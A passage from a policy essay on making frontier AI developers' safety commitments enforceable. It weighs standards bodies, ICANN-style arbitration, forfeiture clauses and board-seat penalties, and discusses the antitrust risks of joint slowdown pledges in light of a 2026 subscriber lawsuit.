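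Regulators might compete by being lenient. Credit rating agencies had government recognition and took fees from the banks whose securities they rated, and before 2008 they gave top grades to mortgage bonds that later failed. Hadfield and Clark answer that the government could withdraw the licence of a regulator that produced bad results. That works well if bad results are frequent and visible, but if catastrophes are rare, a lax regulator could look successful for years. There are also so few frontier developers that losing a single client would hurt a regulator badly.

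A separate standards body could define the terms that companies use in their commitments. In the United States, the nonprofit Financial Accounting Standards Board writes accounting rules, and the Securities and Exchange Commission oversees it. Gallagher offers this as a model because nobody thinks a company should write the accounting rules for its own audit. Pistillo wants bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization to draw up a shared list of "precursory capabilities", the smaller skills a model must have before it can do something dangerous. Companies would then adopt the list in their frameworks by reference. With a shared list, "robust" or "meaningful" would mean the same thing at every company, and companies would detect danger earlier than with a single threshold set at the dangerous capability itself.

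Standards bodies tend to be slow, and companies with a lot at stake can put pressure on them. In 1993 the US accounting standards board proposed that companies treat employee stock options as an expense. Technology companies objected, and the Senate passed a resolution against the proposal by 88 votes to 9. The board backed down and did not make the change compulsory until 2004.

**Arbitration.** Clothing brands in Bangladesh let unions take them to arbitration, but the unions had signed the agreement. A closer model for AI is ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates the internet's domain names. Under its bylaws, people materially affected by its decisions can ask an independent panel whether ICANN has broken its own rules, even if they have no contract with it. In 2010 a panel found that ICANN had not applied its documented policies neutrally when it rejected a .xxx domain for pornographic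 sites. The panel considered its ruling only advisory, but ICANN approved the domain the following year and has since made such decisions binding.

A developer that copied this would have to decide who counts as affected. If anyone could bring a claim, rivals and people with baseless complaints would file dozens. The developer could limit claims to customers, employees and a few named public-interest groups, and charge a fee that is refunded if the claimant wins. Arbitration is usually private, so the commitment should also require the panel to publish its decisions.

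**Forfeiture.** Some companies already pay for missing public goals. The Italian energy company Enel sold bonds whose interest rate would rise by a quarter of a percentage point if it missed certain environmental targets. It missed its emissions target for 2023 and had to pay the higher rate. On $10 billion of debt, an increase of that size is $25 million a year. Bondholders have a strong incentive to claim the money, but they also gain when the company fails, which the scheme is meant to prevent.

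American courts refuse to enforce a fixed payment for breaking a safety promise if they regard it as a penalty, meaning that it is unreasonably large compared with the expected or actual loss. If the monitor was off for a week and no harm resulted, $7 million might look like a penalty. The company could argue that the harm from a missing safeguard is hard to measure, which counts in favour of enforcing a fixed sum. It could also put the money into a trust at the start, with instructions to return it only if the panel certifies that the company kept its promise.

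Founders may fear losing votes more than losing money. The New York Stock Exchange expects companies that list preferred shares to let the holders of those shares elect at least two directors after the company misses the equivalent of six quarterly dividends. A developer could write a similar term into its charter, giving an independent trust extra board seats if an arbitrator finds a serious breach. At Anthropic, where a trust can already elect most of the board, the equivalent would be suspending the founders' special voting share. Investors would probably demand a lower price for shares in a company whose control could change after an arbitration, and founders would fight hard over every finding.

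### Would companies promise less?

One objection to enforceable commitments is that a company will want to promise less if it can lose money or control for breaking a promise. Anthropic and OpenAI have already written thinner documents for legal compliance.

People can rely on a small promise if the developer keeps it. GovAI found that some people lost trust in Anthropic because they had read the pause commitment as binding, despite its escape clause, and Anthropic had not corrected them. With an enforceable text, Anthropic would have had to correct that impression at the start. But promising less also has a drawback. GovAI's researchers thought that dropping the pause commitment made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, because breaking it would have drawn public scrutiny.

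The objection is strongest for promises like the pause commitment, where a company could lose its market position by keeping its word, and much weaker for procedural duties. GovAI suggests that Anthropic could promise minimum staffing or investment for its safety goals, or require board approval before it deploys models above a set capability level. Those promises are cheap, easy to check and unaffected by bad tests. A company could make them enforceable and list its more ambitious aims separately as goals, as long as it didn't advertise the goals as guarantees. Large customers could also make binding promises worth the risk by buying only from developers that sign them.

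### Would joint promises break antitrust law?

Developers say they can't slow down alone, so the obvious remedy is a joint commitment. On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX in a federal court in California over an alleged agreement to slow down together. They want to represent paying subscribers nationwide. Their case centres on 12 September, when Dario Amodei published an essay calling for the industry to slow down together and leaders of the other three companies publicly agreed (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They also cite a July statement in which senior staff from several companies described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow".

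The plaintiffs argue that slower progress makes their subscriptions worth less. They complain that rivals agreed with each other to slow down. They don't object to a company slowing down by itself, or to companies asking the government for regulation or an exemption.

The Sherman Act, the main federal antitrust law, requires an agreement, and the companies can answer that four executives did not make one by saying similar things in public. The plaintiffs may also find it hard to show that a plan less than a week old had already harmed them. No ruling had been reported by early December. Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed* reports that a California federal judge dismissed a separate antitrust claim by ChatGPT users against Microsoft, but that claim concerned OpenAI's use of Microsoft's cloud, so the dismissal is little guide to how a court would treat a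 joint slowdown.

If the plaintiffs prove an agreement to slow down, safety may not be a defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned its members from competing on price. The society argued that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The court replied that the Sherman Act is based on the assumption that competition is good for the public, and that an industry can't decide otherwise. The White House's support for the Accord wouldn't necessarily protect the signatories either. In 1940 the court held that oil companies could not excuse price fixing by showing that federal officials had known about it and gone along with it.

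Amodei had asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", while Sam Altman said that OpenAI didn't need to wait for one. Senators tried to add an antitrust exemption to a defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). But Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to one, and Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that the FTC's chairman doubted the companies' sincerity. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse.

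The companies may not need an antitrust exemption for most of what an enforceable commitment requires. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. Most of the antitrust experts quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption but wanted guidance from the agencies, and one suggested a standard-setting organisation. Rivals routinely agree on how to test products such as fire doors, and an agreement on how to test a monitor would be similar. A joint decision about when to release the next model, however, would be much closer to agreeing on how much to produce.

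A developer can reduce the antitrust risk further by signing its own contract with an outside body. That way it promises its rivals nothing, and its duties don't depend on theirs. An open standards organisation could write the test, and no clause should mention prices, release dates or the pace of research. If the companies do want a joint promise, they can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge a plan. Subscribers could still sue, because the letter doesn't bind private plaintiffs.
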